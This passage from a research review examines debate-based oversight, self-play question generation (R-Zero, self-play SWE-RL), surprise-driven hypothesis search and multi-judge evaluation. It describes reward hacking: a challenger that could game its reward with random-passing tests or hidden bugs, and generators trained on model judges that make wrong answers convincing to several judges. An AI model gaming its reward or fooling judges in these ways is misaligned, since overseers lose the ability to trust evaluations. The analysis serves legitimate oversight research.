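With a limit of 4, the protocol would allow the first argument and reject the other two. A generator rewarded only for flipping a verdict would have the opposite incentive, since verdicts that depend on a single sub-claim are the easiest to flip. But rejecting sensitive arguments excludes most long proofs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

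The chance of catching a lie shrinks with every level of the debate. With d levels it is at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1 in 64 when ρ = 4 and there are three levels. About 190 repetitions would then catch a false answer 95% of the time, and each would need at most one human judgement. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, checking all the claims at the lowest level would instead take 970,299 judgements. With ρ = 50 and three levels, the chance of catching a lie in one run could be as low as 1 in 125,000.

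Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level and no two claims at the lowest level ask the same question, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

human judgements. For ρ = 4, three levels and 95% reliability, that is 58. This lower bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole argument. It assumes that human judgement is a black box, which can answer questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

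Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each question separately, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. Alice must still know the answers to the sub-claims and find a way of dividing the question that isn't too sensitive, but Bob only needs to understand the structure of the argument and choose a sub-claim at random. The proof therefore doesn't rely on an opponent's skill at finding lies, which was central to the original proposal. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent entirely for some computations, including those that would still give the right result if a small share of the human answers were wrong.

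### What the proofs assume about the judge

All three protocols need the judge to be accurate about small claims, or at least to give answers whose probabilities are a reliable standard. In the mathematics, the answer to a question doesn't depend on how confidently or cleverly a debater presents it. Irving and colleagues worried that real judges would favour what they already believed, fail to follow technical debates, or be manipulated. They hoped that short statements would limit manipulation and that the opponent would point out any that occurred. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary of the proposal, states that debate does not try to solve the problem of adversarial examples.

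Later work has not removed this assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open what happens when the judge answers some questions wrongly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left systematic human errors to future research. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* lists robustness to such errors among the requirements for a debate's design. The assumption may also hold better for human judges than for models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the two kinds of judge respond differently.

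When debaters learn from a judge's verdicts, a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides. Suppose the best learner would make at most d mistakes if every verdict were right. On some problems, k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels eventually add only slightly more than k mistakes.

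Their work also includes a constructed example in which cooperation works better than opposition. Opposed debaters may be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and Irving and colleagues proposed a contest because models may not have that goal.

The example of the 99 papers shows why exploitable errors are worse than random ones. If the judge overlooks a random 10% of false marks, a check that would have caught Alice 26% of the time still catches her 23% of the time. But if Alice knows 17 papers that the judge will wrongly accept as supporting the claim, and marks those, the chance falls to zero, because the judge will approve any of them that Bob sends. The argument still passes the sensitivity test.

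## Does a confused solver mean a useful question?

When a solver gives different answers to the same question, supporters of self-written training questions take it as a sign that the solver has something left to learn. Sceptics point out that a badly written question can have the same effect. R-Zero, which trains a Challenger to write questions and a Solver to answer them, is the best evidence here because later researchers have examined its questions.

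### How R-Zero works

In each round of Huang and colleagues' method, the Challenger trains for five updates against the frozen Solver and then writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver's most common answer to each question becomes the label for that question, and a filter removes questions on which the Solver's answers agree very often or very rarely. The Solver then trains on the remaining questions for 15 updates, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

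The Challenger's reward for split answers is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, where p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. This equals twice the smaller of p̂ and 1 − p̂. To penalize repetition, a program groups questions that share many runs of words and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. If a group makes up a quarter of the batch, each of its questions loses 0.25. The total reward can't go below zero.

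Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with a result about how far the Solver S is from S*, the best policy for its reward:

D(S ‖ S*) ≥ p̂(1 − p̂) / 2β²

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is a fixed setting of the training method. The right-hand side is largest at p̂ = ½, so evenly split questions guarantee the most room for improvement. But the Solver is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, so the bound shows how far training could move it towards that answer, and is the same whether or not the answer is correct.

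### Early gains and later decline

Three rounds of training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.58 to 49.07 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Most of the gain came in the first round, which raised the score to 48.06. A Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger reached 44.36, according to Huang and colleagues' project page, so training the Challenger helped.

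They also report a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning, but this figure averages four scores, one of which is the mathematics average. On the three general benchmarks alone, the conference version shows a rise from 26.34 to 31.15, or 4.81 points. The gain is smaller mainly because this version reports a much higher score for the untrained model on one benchmark, 50.58 instead of 37.38.

The labels became less reliable as training continued. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and compared the Solver's labels with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The share that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

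A fourth round reduced the mathematics average from 49.07 to 46.52, and smaller models began to decline sooner. Wrong labels probably explain only part of the decline. In a separate check with Gemini as the reference, a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces a model's variety and amplifies its biases.

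### Three questions with the same reward

An example shows why the reward can't be used to tell a useful question from a useless one. Suppose the Challenger asks how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 333 multiples of 3, 199 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both. The 66 must be subtracted twice, so the answer is 333 + 199 − 132 = 400. Subtracting them once gives 466, and not subtracting them at all gives 532.

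Suppose the Challenger asks for the third side of a right triangle with sides of length 3 and 4. The answer is 5 if the two given sides meet at the right angle, but √7 if the side of length 4 is the longest.

| Question | Solver's ten answers | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, usually solved | 400 five times, 466 three times, 532 twice | 1 | 400, correct |
| Counting, usually missed | 466 five times, 400 three times, 532 twice | 1 | 466, wrong |
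| Triangle | 5 five times, √7 three times, "5 or √7" twice | 1 | 5, one of two possible answers |

All three cases have p̂ = 0.5, earn the maximum reward and pass the filter. Training on the counting question makes the Solver more reliable if it usually gets the question right, but reinforces the mistake if it usually gets it wrong. On the triangle question, training rewards answers that rely on an unstated assumption and gives nothing to the two that mention both possibilities.

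If training succeeds, the Solver will soon give the same answer ten times out of ten in every case. The noisy television stays unpredictable, but training on majority labels can make the Solver answer an ambiguous question consistently without teaching it anything true. So a later fall in uncertainty doesn't show that the original uncertainty came from a real gap in the Solver's ability.

### Invalid and repeated questions

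In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), who include R-Zero's lead author, measured how often R-Zero rewards such questions. They drew 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, attempt each one and judge whether it was valid. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. These percentages imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. This is probably because the filter removes questions on which nearly all the answers match, which are often clear and easy.

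Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove badly posed questions. In their test, switching it off lowered the mathematics average from 49.07 to 47.35. The filter may help by removing questions that are too easy, even though it also leaves a higher share of invalid ones.

Of 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training data, 29% contained a contradiction, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% left out necessary information. A Solver that produces a number for a contradictory question has to ignore one of the conditions, and different attempts may ignore different ones.

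To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, keeping the subject the same and the difficulty as close as possible. The two models improved at a similar rate at first, then diverged. The final mathematics average was 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the invalid ones. The untrained model scored 46.17 in the paper's main comparison, so training on the set with invalid questions raised the average by only 0.37 points.

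This is the most direct evidence that a split in the answers is not enough to make a question useful. However, a much stronger model wrote the repairs, so some of the gain may come from better questions in general and not just from removing the faults.

Wrong labels were also a problem. R-Zero's mathematics average peaked at 49.10 in the third of ten rounds and fell to 34.60 by the tenth, far below the untrained model. In the tenth round, 49% of the questions were valid, a higher share than in the fifth, but the majority answer used as the label was correct for only about 2% of those valid questions, so only about 1% of all questions were both valid and correctly labelled.

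The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types of exercise made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it groups questions by similar wording. In one sample, it split the most common type into 22 groups. If 44 questions in a batch of 100 were versions of one exercise, the penalty for each would be 0.44 if they were grouped together, but only 0.02 if they were split into 22 pairs.

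### How a challenger can win without teaching

Wei, Sun and colleagues argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026) that a sufficiently capable challenger could earn its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing. They trained one language model to play both roles on real software projects. The challenger introduces a bug and supplies tests that detect it, and the solver tries to repair the code so that the tests pass. Programs first check that the bug is real, for example by confirming that tests which passed on the original code now fail.

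If a share s of the solver's eight attempts succeeds, a valid bug earns the challenger

r = 1 − 1.8s

unless every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, in which case the reward is −0.8. One success in eight earns 0.775, and four earn 0.1. A bug that is too hard may go unsolved in all eight attempts, so the challenger does best to aim for a success rate of about 20%.

A challenger that writes the tests could guarantee a 20% success rate by adding a test that passes at random 20% of the time. The solver would then have no way to improve. Requiring a test to give the same result whenever it runs on the same code would not prevent this, because the test could pass or fail based on a random-looking number computed from the text of the solver's code, which changes between attempts. If the designers didn't let the challenger write or change the tests, it could instead hide a random failure in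 the program and make the codebase too confusing for the solver to find it.

R-Zero has a similar loophole. If the Challenger's question were "Pick 0 or 1 at random" and the Solver did so, the Challenger's average reward would be about 0.75.

Even without tricks based on chance, a challenger can keep the solver at the right success rate by adjusting one narrow kind of difficulty. Wei and colleagues call this a tunnel-vision strategy and say that it applies to other self-play systems too. For example, the challenger can ask the solver to multiply longer and longer numbers, or chain problems together and require it to get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right 80% of the time, a chain of seven has a 21% success rate. At 90%, a chain of 15 has the same success rate. The solver may get a little better at these problems, but it never sees a new kind. R-Zero's concentration on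 a few types of exercise looks like a mild case of this.

More training therefore isn't always better. In a zero-sum game such as chess, long self-play pushes both players to play better. But a challenger rewarded for keeping a solver at a certain success rate isn't pushed to teach the solver anything.

Wei and colleagues did not observe these extreme strategies, and suggest that a challenger might not discover them unless it understood its own training. Their system improved by 10.4 points on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on tasks that people wrote or selected. To use the reward without optimising it fully, they recommend basing challenges on a wide range of real material and stopping the challenger from moving far from its original instructions.

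### Checking the questions before rewarding the split

*Questioning the Questions* proposes a fix called R-Quest, which still rewards split answers, but only on questions that pass two checks. Li and colleagues first train the solver to answer "invalid" when a question is faulty, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. During self-play, the solver gives nine verdicts on each question, and the question-writer receives a negative reward if more than half are "invalid".

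A frozen copy of the original model then compares the question with eight others from the same batch and withholds the reward if any of them is essentially the same exercise. The question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch repeats the exercise, and a 6% chance if 30% does.

R-Quest reached its best mathematics score, 51.92, in the tenth round, when R-Zero had fallen to 34.60. From the fourth round onwards, at least 94.5% of its questions were valid. Performance collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check. Removing the repetition check caused a smaller decline, and performance stayed above that of the untrained model. These results suggest that a split in the answers can help identify useful questions once a separate check has established that the questions make sense.

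The check is still crude. By the tenth round, the solver rejected 86% of invalid questions in a separate test set but, judging by its overall accuracy, it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. The method also depends on labels from a stronger model, so it no longer starts from zero data.

A simpler repair uses only the votes. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) discard a question unless its most common answer leads the second most common by a set ratio. This avoids training on labels that could easily change if the solver answered again. But the votes are five, three and two in all three cases in the table above, so the rule would either keep all three or discard all three, whatever the ratio.

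*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* replaces the uncertainty score with the difference between the solver's accuracy with and without tools. An ambiguous question should earn little if tools don't make it clearer. After three rounds, this reward outperformed R-Zero's by 1.5 points with one model and 0.6 with another. However, the reward measures accuracy against the challenger's own answer, which may be wrong.

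### Asking different solvers

Selvendran and Zhang address a different weakness. If one solver answers 466 ten times out of ten, R-Zero's reward is zero even though the answer is wrong. Comparing it with a second solver that always answers 400 would reveal the disagreement. They keep R-Zero's uncertainty score and add half of their score for disagreement among three solvers.

The resulting Solver averaged 1.34 points more than R-Zero's on three sets of competition mathematics, but 0.60 points less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper attributes the lower GSM8K score to a smaller training set with fewer routine questions. The disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72 during the Challenger's training, so the Challenger learned to divide the solvers.

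The evidence that this produced better questions is weak. The experiment ran for only one round, so we can't tell from it whether disagreement prevents the later decline. The new Solver also benefited from one more round of Challenger training than the R-Zero baseline, which could account for some or all of the gain. Selvendran and Zhang don't report how many questions were valid.

Different solvers can also disagree because the question is faulty. On the triangle problem, one solver might always answer 5 and another always √7. Mutual information would count this split as reducible uncertainty, although no further training could reveal which triangle was intended. Disagreement helps find mistakes that one solver makes consistently, but the question itself still needs to be checked.

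### Running code to get the answer

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes and solves coding tasks, and the correct answers come from running code. In one type of task, the model writes a short program and an input, then predicts the output. Running the program gives the correct output, so the label doesn't depend on a vote. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the question is also unambiguous.

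Despite its correct labels, Absolute Zero scored slightly lower than R-Zero in Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base. It averaged 52.68 in mathematics, against 53.72 for R-Zero, and 34.40 in general reasoning, against 34.50. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking the labels, because Absolute Zero practises on code and R-Zero on mathematics, and because R-Zero's scores were taken before its performance declined.

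Chae, Alam and Rastogi (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) tested the 50% success-rate target more directly. They used R-Zero's formula to reward the question-writer in Absolute Zero, but with true success rates instead of agreement. Accuracy on validation problems fell by 2%. This is evidence that 50% isn't the best target, even when the labels are correct, though they tested only one system and small models.

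The trained model did better than the original when each had a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore have mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

Running code can't prevent a tunnel-vision strategy, because a challenger can keep writing longer versions of one valid program. Running code also limits what the model can learn. Wei, Sun and colleagues point out that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might master the language but would not learn what real software projects contain.

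*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers across the wider field and found that systems tended to improve more when their feedback was more reliable. Formal proof checkers were the most reliable kind of feedback, and a model's assessment of itself was the least. This suggests that better checks help, but tasks with reliable checkers may also be easier to improve on for other reasons.

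### What would settle the dispute

Li and colleagues' matched test varied the validity of the questions and kept their subject and difficulty roughly the same. The missing experiment would vary the solver's agreement with itself among valid questions. Researchers could take a large pool of generated questions, use a gold check to remove the invalid ones and supply correct answers, then train identical solvers on sets of equal size. One set would contain questions on which about five of the solver's ten answers matched, another those on which nine matched, and a third questions chosen without regard to agreement.

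If the evenly split questions produced the largest gains on new problems, that would support the view that inconsistent answers indicate a weakness that training can fix. If all three sets produced equal gains, R-Zero's early gains must have come from something else, such as practice with the format or a greater variety of questions. Repeating the comparison with the solver's majority answers as labels would show how much of the benefit remains when gold answers aren't available.

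A different experiment is needed to test whether the reward itself causes the decline in quality. Li and colleagues' measurements begin after the Challenger's first round of training, so they don't show what share of an untrained Challenger's questions are valid. Researchers could measure that share first, then follow it over ten or more rounds with two Challengers, one rewarded for split answers and the other given the same reward only for questions that pass a gold check. Each version would need several runs, because many of the reported differences are only one or two points. The outcome should be accuracy on new problems with known answers, since training on majority labels can raise agreement even when the labels are wrong.

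## Does a surprised model mean a new finding?

R-Zero rewards a question when a solver model's repeated answers to it differ, without using any evidence from outside the model. AutoDiscovery, a hypothesis search system built by Agarwal and colleagues, tests a hypothesis on a real dataset and rewards it if the results change a language model's answer about whether it is true. The data should make this a better guide to new findings than inconsistency alone. But the model may also change its answer because it had not learned a published fact, or because the analysis was wrong.

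### How AutoDiscovery works

The user supplies a dataset and a budget, but no research question. Language-model agents propose an experiment, predict its outcome, write and run the code, and review the results. In the main tests, GPT-4o filled all these roles and was also the judge, which gave 30 true-or-false answers before each experiment and 30 after.

Suppose the judge answers "true" eight times out of ten before the experiment and once out of ten after it. The belief before is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The belief after, which pools both sets of answers, is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The divergence between the two beliefs, known as Bayesian surprise, is about 2.4. The search receives a reward of 1 because the mean has crossed 0.5.

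This rule treats some changes oddly:

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 |

In the second row, an almost complete reversal earns no reward. One extra "true" earns the full reward in the third row, though it could easily be due to chance. In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues replaced the rule with a reward that grows with the change in the mean. They also replaced true and false with five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

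They kept the pooling because the judge gives too little weight to its prior belief. GPT-4o's average belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After it read 25 statements for the claim and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. Pooling the answers from before and after the reading gave 0.74.

The search arranges hypotheses in a tree, and the model writes each new one after reading the results on the path above it. To choose where to go next, the search gives each branch the score

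s/v + C √(2 ln V / v)

where s is the number of surprises in the branch, v is the number of tests there, V is the number of tests in the parent branch, and C sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Suppose C = 1 and the parent branch has had 12 tests. A branch with four surprises in ten tests scores 1.10, and one with no surprises in two tests scores 1.58, so the search tries the neglected branch. If that branch still has no surprises after ten tests, its score falls to 0.77 and the search returns to the other.

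### What the first tests measured

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. The system found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, it did no better than a simpler search that always followed the most successful branch. These results show how well the search raises its own reward, but not whether the surprises are discoveries.

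A human study came closer to answering that question. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses that had surprised the model, drawn from searches with four different rewards. Of the hypotheses from the search that rewarded Bayesian surprise, 67% also surprised the raters. In the other three searches, the reward came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising (11% also surprised the raters), interesting (15%) or useful (21%).

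The raters, whom the paper calls domain experts, were recruited online and had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field, but did not necessarily specialize in the dataset's subject. Those who said they knew the subject well were surprised about as often as the others, which is some evidence that the surprises did not depend on ignorance of the subject. The raters reported how strongly they believed each hypothesis, but were not asked whether anyone had already published the result. They also found the hypotheses from all four searches about equally interesting and useful, so the extra surprise did not measurably increase their value.

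Agarwal and colleagues checked the analyses of 175 hypotheses from a single dataset. Two annotators from the research team judged 98.6% of the experiments valid, meaning that the data allowed them and that they could help confirm the hypothesis. They judged that the code faithfully followed the plan in 98.0% of cases. This is good evidence that the system usually runs the test it describes, but not that its conclusions are true, because a faithful analysis can still give a false result by chance.

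### Four causes of a surprise

A change in the judge's answers can have at least four causes, and any of them could move the mean from 0.75 to 0.45.

| Cause | What would identify it | What AutoDiscovery checks |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Confirmation in fresh data, and no earlier report | Neither |
| A known fact that the judge lacked | A search of the literature | Nothing |
| A finding that repeats an earlier one | Comparison with earlier results from the same search | Duplicates at first, and implied results since June 2026 |
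| A faulty or weak analysis | An independent analysis, preferably of fresh data | Failed code and departures from the plan |

### Repeated findings

AutoDiscovery's judge is frozen, and its starting belief, or prior, did not account for what the search had already found, so the system could count closely related findings as separate surprises. Suppose a search finds that fish in colder rivers evolve faster, then tests whether fish in northern rivers do too. If the judge's belief starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.8 both times, the system counts two surprises. A judge given the first result might start at 0.7 for the second, so its belief would shift by only 0.1. A curiosity bonus based on prediction error shrinks in such cases because the model making the predictions keeps training.

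The system's developers corrected this in June 2026. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) compared these static priors with updated ones. The developers obtained each updated prior by showing the judge the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its belief. They counted a surprise when the mean then moved by at least 0.3.

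Updated priors reduced the number of surprises by a net 37.5%, a share the paper describes as spurious. Of about 85 surprises in an average search of 200 hypotheses, 53.5% disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared where earlier results had led the judge to predict the wrong outcome. The reduction depends on how the judge receives the earlier results. Giving the judge all of them reduced the count by 33%, and a more elaborate memory system reduced it by 28%.

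Experts in neuroscience and social science gave some support to the correction. They judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience (29.54%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). The paper's introduction calls these hypotheses derivable from earlier discoveries, which is a stronger claim, because one finding can make another more likely without implying it. The samples are also small.

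Rewarding the search for surprise relative to updated priors did not help by itself. It produced almost the same number of corrected surprises as the old reward, probably because the reward only chose the branch, and the system then picked one of that branch's untested hypotheses at random. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it picks them:

1. It discards near-duplicates of hypotheses that it has already tested.
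2. It drops a hypothesis if earlier results move the judge's prior by more than 0.2.
3. From what remains, it chooses the hypothesis least similar to earlier ones.

These changes raised the corrected count by 30.62%, or about 41 surprises in a search of 500 hypotheses. Removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of the gain. The evaluation again used a language model's surprise, not experts or fresh data. The second step can also drop a hypothesis whose test would have contradicted the earlier results. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look.

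### Facts that the judge did not know

Priors are updated only with findings from the same search, so a fact from the published literature can still surprise the judge. This appears to have happened in the main example in *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), which announced a public version of the system and was published by Ai2, an institute that helped develop it. In breast cancer data, patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in another gene, TP53, than expected by chance. The judge's average belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the oncologists working with Ai2 found the pattern striking.

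But in 2015 *Clinical next generation sequencing to identify actionable aberrations* had reported that TP53 and PIK3CA mutations tend not to occur together (p = 0.00004). That study covered several kinds of cancer, and suggested that the reason might be that the two mutations are common in different subtypes of breast cancer. Counts from 4,485 primary breast tumours in *S100a4 upregulation in Pik3caH1047R;Trp53R270H;MMTV-Cre-driven mammary tumors promotes metastasis* (2019) show the same pattern, with TP53 mutations in 49% of tumours that had a PIK3CA mutation and 67% of those that didn't. The judge's neutral prior therefore reflected a gap in the model's knowledge of published results.

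Some surprises lead to new work. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes a study by the economist Sanchaita Hazra of how academics edit abstracts written by AI. AutoDiscovery found that people with doctorates made substantially more edits than those with lower degrees, an effect Hazra had not been looking for. She later confirmed the result independently and published it. The developer chose to publicise this one success, so it shows that such findings are possible but not how common they are.

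A literature check could help separate new facts from known ones, but such checks vary widely in quality. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised published papers as 380 new research proposals. They also collected 400 generated ideas that, according to a language model's labels, researchers later published. One existing check rejected all the disguised papers, but also 96% of the later-published ideas. Another rejected nothing in either group. The two best checks, including one they designed, caught about 97% of the disguised papers and rejected less than 4% of the later-published ideas. The task was easier than a real search because the original paper was always in a pool of at most 20.

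### Faulty and weak analyses

Even a correct statistical test sometimes gives the wrong answer, and a search for surprises selects for those cases. Suppose a test detects 80% of real effects and reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. If half of the hypotheses tested are true, about 6% of the positive results will be false. If only 10% are true, about 36% will be false. So if the judge's prior is reasonably accurate, the positive results that surprise it most are the most likely to be false.

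Negative results have the same problem. If a hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true and the same test finds no effect, the hypothesis still has a 65% chance of being true, because the test is more likely to have missed a real effect than the hypothesis is to be false. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were changes from supported to unsupported. One printed example used data from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes the link between Alzheimer's pathology and a cognitive score. It found no effect (p = 0.98), but the software warned that the variables might overlap too much to separate. A judge that treats such a result as evidence against the hypothesis may change its answer for a poor reason.

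Running more tests produces more false positives. If none of 500 hypotheses were true, testing them at a 5% significance threshold would still produce about 25 false positives. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) proposes software that adjusts for every test an automated system runs. The software also prevents the code that fits a model from accessing validation data, because generated code may train on that data by mistake and produce misleadingly low p-values.

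### Measuring surprise where the truth is known

Most real datasets come without a list of the true hypotheses, so it is hard to say how many surprises are real. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) avoided this problem by using two public tables of how neural networks perform under thousands of settings. Language models proposed claims such as "this change helps more when that setting is high". A program checked each claim against the tables, and a panel of other models supplied the prior beliefs.

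The way Yang and Shi first asked for those beliefs created a false result. They asked only how likely an effect was to be higher, and treated the remainder as the chance that it was lower. The panel usually gave "no difference" the highest probability, and this was counted as belief in "lower". A true "lower" claim could therefore almost never count as surprising, although more than half of the true claims were "lower" claims. With this measure, letting Claude Opus 5.5 read experimental results seemed to double its surprising true claims on one table, from 1.08 to 2.12 per run. The gain disappeared when they asked about all three outcomes, then returned when they added a GPT model to the panel. So whether a result counted as surprising depended on how they asked the question and which models answered it.

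They also let an optimiser revise the instructions for proposing claims, using a judge's ratings of novelty and quality as the reward. The ratings rose, but the share of claims that were true fell by between 46% and 68%. The revised instructions had banned as obvious the two kinds of claim that were most often true. This was a single optimisation run, so other runs might go differently.

Another procedure did better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 30 claims, then kept ten that it was supposed to consider likely but expect other models to doubt. Yang and Shi scored each set of claims by

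R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that the panel's beliefs implied. A true claim with π = 0.3 adds 0.7, and a false one subtracts 0.3, so a surprising claim earns credit only if it is true. Compared with asking for ten claims directly, the procedure raised R by 1.77 per run and the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. Much of the gain came from a few claims that recurred across runs. Once Yang and Shi allowed for this, the gain was not statistically significant when they measured surprise against Sonnet's own prior beliefs.

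## Does fooling several judges show that something is real?

A result can surprise one model but not another, as Yang and Shi found when they added a GPT model to their panel. Researchers therefore often test an output on judges that played no part in producing it. If the output succeeds against those judges too, researchers say it transfers, and some take transfer as evidence that the output reflects something real rather than one judge's quirk.

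The argument depends on the judges making unrelated mistakes. If three such judges each accept a wrong answer 10% of the time, all three will accept the same wrong answer only 0.1% of the time. A quirk that comes from one model's random starting weights shouldn't affect a model that another company built.

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, used this argument to defend a reward. They study search engines that write answers and cite web pages, which gives site owners a reason to rewrite their pages to attract citations. Their reward favours rewrites that bring out facts already in the earlier version of the page, such as the battery life of a pair of earphones. GPT-4o-mini counts those facts. To check that the reward didn't depend on this one judge, they had models from three companies score two sets of rewrites, one from simulations with the new reward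 and one from simulations with an ordinary defence that warns the search engine about manipulation.

| Judge | Average score, ordinary defence | Average score, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.213 | 0.243 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.180 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.244 | 0.273 |

All three judges preferred the second set, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the rewrites and not from one particular judge. That is a fair reading of the table, although the differences are small and have no margins of error. The judges' agreement doesn't establish that the facts are true, because the reward only compares a rewrite with the earlier version of the page. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a false statement already on the page can earn credit. If the original page exaggerated the battery life, all three judges could correctly mark the rewrite as matching it.

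### Wrong answers that several judges accept

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on transfer. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on its own verdicts on grade-school mathematics problems. It wrote four answers to each problem, then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training made the answers it had accepted more likely and the ones it had rejected less likely. Zhou turned off step-by-step reasoning while the model wrote its answers, which kept its accuracy at about 20% and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

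The gold check, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor, compared each final answer with the known solution. It never appeared in a prompt or affected training. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou repeated the training with the known solutions as the reward, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

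Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Right answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

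These figures come from the panel's best run. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Three judges with the same individual error rates but unrelated mistakes would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers in that run, so overlap between the judges' mistakes explains only part of the panel's failure. The larger problem is that training against one judge raised the error rates of all the others.

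Zhou's explanation is that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, three judges would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they respond to the same cue, they all accept it 36.5% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, that rate rises to 73%.

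Using the whole panel as the reward did not help. The generator learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

In another experiment, fooling a second judge was a sign of reward hacking. Gemma-3-12B served as both generator and judge in five training runs, and in three of them the generator learned to exploit the judge. Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge the answers from two of those three runs and from one run without exploitation. Qwen's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% on the exploited runs, and fell to 31% on the other.

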